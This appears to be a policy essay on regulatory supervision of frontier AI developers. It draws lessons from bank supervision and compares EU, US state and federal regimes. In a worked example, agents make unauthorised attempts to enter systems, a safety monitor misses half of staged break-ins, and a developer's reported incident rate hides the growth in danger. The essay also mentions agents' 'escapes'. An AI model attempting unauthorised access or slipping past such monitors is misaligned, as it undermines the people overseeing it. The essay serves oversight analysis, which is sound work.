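Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An examiner with access to those emails would have had good reason to ask about the checks, even without a measure of how dangerous the models were.

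This is a good argument against choosing fixed limits too early, but it does not show that supervisors would do better. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only if no other approach can achieve their aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. The history of bank supervision casts most doubt on the last condition.

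### Why bank supervisors hesitate

Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Tarullo thinks capital and liquidity rules now largely set that standard, and that supervisors should look for banks that obey the rules but are still riskier than the rules were meant to allow. AI has no such rules, so its supervisors would have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for the benefits of a new model.

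A supervisor's decision to restrain companies is hard to defend when business is good. In January 2006, bank regulators proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm economic growth. Over the next few years more than 500 banks failed, many of them after large losses on commercial property. An AI supervisor who wanted to delay a popular model would probably face similar complaints, and nobody could prove that the delay had prevented a disaster.

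Examiners also have career reasons not to act. If an examiner raises an unusual concern and senior officials dismiss it, both colleagues and the bank may take that examiner less seriously. When Tarullo asked supervisors about this, they generally answered that a bank failure was unlikely and some time in the future, whereas departing from their superiors' priorities would hurt them immediately.

Even leaders who want strict supervision can make this worse by adding the dangers they identify to a list of priorities. Examiners then work through the list because nobody can blame them for following it, and the longer it is, the less time they have for a danger that is not on it. Examiners may also press banks over minor problems on the list to show that they are doing their job, so supervision can be too harsh about those problems while being too lax about dangers the list omits.

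Outsiders rarely notice when supervision is too lax. A bank that thinks its examiners are too strict can complain to their superiors or to a member of Congress, but the public cannot see what examiners have missed until a bank fails. People living beside a polluted river usually have a better idea of whether environmental inspectors are doing their job.

Staffing at bank supervisors has not kept up with the growth of the largest banks either. The combined assets of the five largest US bank holding companies grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. Over the same period, the number of examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency grew by about 27%.

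Tarullo does not conclude that supervision is useless. The public learns most about it when a bank fails, and rarely hears about the failures it prevented. Decisions that seemed reasonable at the time can look foolish in hindsight. Studies of larger samples of banks suggest, on the whole, that supervision has made banking safer. But similar mistakes preceded the savings and loan crisis, the 2008 crisis and the failures of 2023, so it is hard to blame them on a few careless examiners.

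These supervisors hesitated even though they had capital ratios. The lack of a number is therefore only part of the problem for AI supervisors, who might be reluctant to use even a perfect measure.

An AI supervisor would have one advantage over bank supervisors, because it would have only five to ten frontier developers to oversee. After 2008 the Federal Reserve created a joint programme for the largest banks in which examiners from different teams, economists and market specialists compare what they see. Examiners can raise a worry informally before committing themselves to it. Tarullo thinks the main obstacle to extending the programme is the cost of staffing it for thousands of banks. With teams as large as those the Federal Reserve had for the biggest banks in 2014, an AI supervisor would need only 75 to 200 examiners, though finding that many people with the right skills would still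 be difficult.

### Capture and arbitrary decisions

Regulatory capture happens when officials put the interests of the companies they oversee ahead of the public's. An examiner might go easy on a company in the hope of a job there, or come to see things as its staff do after years of working with them. Wills thinks the risk is greatest where companies can pay much more than the government, as AI developers can.

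Tarullo doubts that examiners' hopes of working for a bank explain much of what went wrong in banking, since a bank should prefer to hire a rigorous examiner over a compliant one. One study he cites found that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise, especially when enforcement becomes stricter. This may apply less to AI, because examiners could become rich by joining a developer before its shares rose in value, and so might avoid offending any potential employer.

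Supervisors can rotate examiners between companies and make them wait several years before going to work for one. They can also have a single team examine the same issue at every company, which bank regulators call a horizontal review. By comparing companies, the team would probably notice if one developer's examiners had accepted weak monitoring. However, the Federal Reserve has recently limited the use of these reviews.

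Political pressure may be harder to guard against. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court struck down the law that stopped presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the ruling to cover two of the three federal bank regulators too, but probably not the Federal Reserve. If the president could dismiss the head of an AI agency at will, a developer that wanted lighter treatment could go to the White House instead of trying to win over its examiners.

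Discretion can also lead to arbitrary decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published the blueprint for federal law *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, writes that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing" releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, American developers already face official discretion without published reasons or a clear way to appeal.

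An AI supervisor could reduce both risks by giving written reasons for its decisions, including decisions not to act. After the 2023 bank failures, the Government Accountability Office recommended a clearer process for escalating examiners' concerns. Tarullo describes a version in which named officials must review a concern by a deadline. A court or inspector general could then find out who knew about a problem and what they did. Tarullo thinks this could help slightly, but it would not remove the career incentives that discourage examiners from raising concerns.

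Tarullo is more hopeful about using AI to supervise banks. A model would read banks' data and confidential reports and flag possible problems, and examiners would have to record what they did about each one. Examiners could then raise an awkward issue without taking sole responsibility for it. A supervisor of AI developers could do the same, but would have to be careful about using a model made by one of the companies it oversees.

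### What officials have to prove before they act

If a bank's capital ratio falls below a set level, prompt corrective action begins without anyone having to prove that the bank will fail. Officials who supervise AI developers have no such number, so their power depends much more on what they must legally prove and to whom.

The European Commission has the strongest powers in force. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the AI Act, it may require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict or recall a model where this is "necessary and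 appropriate". Neither standard requires proof that a disaster is close. By early December, however, the Commission had done no more than ask OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' escapes.

American state laws are much narrower. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, makes false statements or fails to report an incident. New York's law allows similar lawsuits from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general has to prove only that the company broke a duty, which is easier than proving that its model is dangerous. But neither law lets officials stop a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule.

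Federal policy is still mostly voluntary. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). As Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for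 technical controls by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Stan adds that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The auditors could still find serious faults, and ignoring them might later count against a board in court. But auditors can only report a dangerous model, and the company decides what to do about it.

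A FINRA-style body could go further if developers had to join it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a stockbroker if its hearing panel finds that the broker more likely than not broke a rule, and the broker can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nobody has created an AI version, which would first need rules for its members to follow.

Two other proposals would give the government power to halt a model, but they differ on whether officials must go to court first. Anthropic's draft bill would let officials block a model only if they showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws. Under ARI's blueprint, named senior officials could issue an emergency order that took effect at once. The order would lapse after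 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, that usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which can be less than the evidence needed to show that the conclusion is more likely true than not.

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest official action | What officials must show |
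|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Restrict or recall a model | That this is necessary and appropriate |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force | Sue for a fine | A broken duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Sue for a fine | A broken duty |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | |
| FINRA-style body | Proposed | Possibly suspension | A broken rule |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposed | Block a model through a court | Imminent catastrophic risk |
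| ARI's blueprint | Proposed | Halt a model, then go to court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |

These standards can differ greatly from the one a cost-benefit calculation would suggest. Suppose a one-month delay costs $500 million and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $100 billion, if one were coming. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. A judge who had to find that catastrophe was imminent would surely want a much higher probability. But if officials halted every model with a 0.5% chance of disaster, about 199 of every 200 delays would be unnecessary, and developers and Congress might soon stop trusting them.

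Wills would avoid some of this difficulty by banning training above a certain scale unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors could then delay a model or revoke a licence, much as bank regulators can withhold approval of a merger. The developer would have to prove its case to the supervisor, who would otherwise have to prove one in court. This suits a field where measurements are poor and the possible harms are severe, but it would delay a larger number of harmless models, so it needs deadlines and a right of appeal.

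### A quarterly return with conflicting readings

Suppose the law required every frontier developer to file four measures each quarter, and one developer reported:

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated break-ins completed, out of 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Agents' detected attempts to enter systems without permission, per 100,000 hours | 4 | 2 |
| Outside reviewers' grade for the safety case (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 2 | 3 |
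| Expected cyber damage per year, after safeguards | $50 million | $60 million |

The model has become much better at hacking, but its incident rate has halved. The safety case is somewhat weaker, and the damage estimate has barely changed. Averaging the four measures would hide how differently they have changed, which is the most useful information in the return.

A supervisor should be able to question a developer on very little evidence, because a false alarm at this stage does little harm. If each of the four measures had a 5% chance of moving suspiciously by luck, and the measures were independent, about 19% of returns would contain at least one false alarm. Eight developers filing four times a year would produce about six such returns a year. Only about 1.4% of returns would contain two or more false alarms, or roughly one return every two years.

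Here the increase in the test score is too large to be luck, since its 95% range is about 17 to 43 points. The supervisor asks what changed and gets these answers:

- The developer has a new model, which it tested with the same computing budget as the old one.
- It recorded 40 unauthorised attempts in each quarter, but its agents' hours rose from one million to two million. The agents spent the extra million hours summarising documents without internet access, and made no attempts during that work. In the original kind of work, the rate is still 4.
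- The reviewers lowered their grade because the safety case relies on a monitor that caught 80% of staged break-in attempts, but the developer had run that test only on the old model.
- The damage estimate uses the same 80%. Without the monitor the expected damage would be $300 million, and the developer assumes that only a fifth of it gets through.

The supervisor should send in outside evaluators because the incident count, the safety case and the damage estimate all depend on one monitor that nobody has tested on the new model. That is reason enough, even though no reading has crossed a limit and nobody has shown that harm is likely. The supervisor should also send in evaluators if the developer refuses to answer, since otherwise a developer could avoid an examination by staying silent.

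Suppose the evaluators stage 100 break-in attempts with the new model and the monitor catches 50. If it also catches half of real attempts, the 40 recorded this quarter mean there were about 80, compared with 50 last quarter. In the original kind of work, the estimated rate has risen from 5 to 8 per 100,000 hours. The damage estimate becomes $150 million, three times last quarter's figure. By all four measures, the danger now appears to have grown.

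If a monitor misses half of the agents' break-in attempts, a supervisor would be justified in cutting those agents off from the internet until the developer repairs it, but not yet in shutting down the whole model, which also does harmless work on documents. Shutting down the model would require more direct evidence, for example that agents had broken into an outside system and the developer could not reliably stop them. A high test score or damage estimate should not be enough alone, because the score does not show what the model will do and the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

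The law would largely determine what happened next. The Commission could treat a similar finding from its own evaluation as a serious and substantiated concern and require the developer to fix the monitor. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would probably fail to show that catastrophe was imminent. California could sue only if the developer had broken a duty, such as a promise in its framework to retest the monitor for each new model. Under the accord, the auditor would report to the board committee.

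ARI's blueprint contains a stricter option, under which development or deployment should stop while a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. This could halt the agents as soon as the reviewers questioned the 80% figure, before anyone had tested it. The developer would have a strong incentive to test the monitor quickly, but an overcautious reviewer could delay a safe model. Limiting the stop to work that depends on the disputed safeguard would reduce the delay.

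A timid supervisor could still accept the halved incident rate and ask no more questions, as SVB's supervisors may have done when the bank called its liquidity shortfall "operational". To make that harder, the law could require the developer to answer within ten working days and the supervisor to issue a written decision within another ten, giving reasons if it decides not to send evaluators.
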